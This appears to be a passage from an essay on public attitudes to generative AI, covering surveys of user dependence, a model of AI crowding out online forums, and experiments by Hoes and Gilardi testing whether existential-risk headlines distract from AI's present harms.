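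Many young people expect to need AI whether or not they like it. In the survey reported by Boston 25 News, 52% of young respondents said they would have to know how to use it if they continued their education, and 48% expected to need it at work. Tech Policy Press cites a 2024 survey in which Harvard students without financial aid were twice as likely to pay for premium AI as students with aid, which could pressure the others to keep up. People who use a bundled assistant, by contrast, may not have chosen it at all.

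YouGov came closer to asking about a world without AI. In its poll, 42% of British adults, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, according to TechRadar's *It's not just you*. But the poll included people who don't use AI, and respondents had no money at stake. The results show that many people object to generative AI, but not how many users feel trapped.

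AI can also leave people worse off when others stop contributing to something they shared. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) models users who choose between an AI service and an online forum that becomes more useful as more people use it. It proves that the AI company's most profitable training schedule can leave users worse off than if they had only the forum. The proof doesn't show that this has happened.

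*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of American adults in which most LLM users were generally positive about their experience. But 51% said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers. Some people may value a tool highly because they have come to depend on it, and asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up can't separate this dependence from the tool's other benefits.

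To show that people benefit from AI, researchers would need to know how many use it repeatedly by choice and how much they would value it if others stopped using it too. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 provide good evidence of private benefit for a large minority of users, but they did not measure that value. Researchers could measure it by offering students or colleagues money to give up chatbots together, as Bursztyn and colleagues did for social media.

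### Distraction from present harms

The open letter of March 2023 cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, in its first footnote. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter within days. They published their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that use it. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

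Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their support for the letter's proposal to label media as real or synthetic. But they objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust ChatGPT too much and hides the responsibility of the companies that build it. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint in a *Nature* editorial that year, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

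In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about future catastrophe makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

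The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
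|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

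A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone.

Only one of the seven effects is in the direction that distraction would produce. That effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had every participant rate every statement. The evidence therefore counts fairly strongly against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage.

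The experiments also measured worry. People can worry about two things at once, but a committee with one free afternoon or a foundation with one grant has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Talk of extinction probably did not draw attention away from AI's present harms overall. News outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks, and the share of articles that mentioned AGI did not grow in the first six months after ChatGPT's launch. New York's schools and Italy's privacy regulator also acted on present harms. But this evidence can't show whether governments would have done more about bias or labor conditions if nobody had talked about extinction.

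The critics' argument depends on the number of people affected by present harms, not the total number of ChatGPT users. User counts for 2025 and 2026 leave out affected people who have never opened a chatbot, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. To test the claim about attention, researchers would need records of how legislators, funders and regulators divided their time and money before and after warnings about catastrophe became common.
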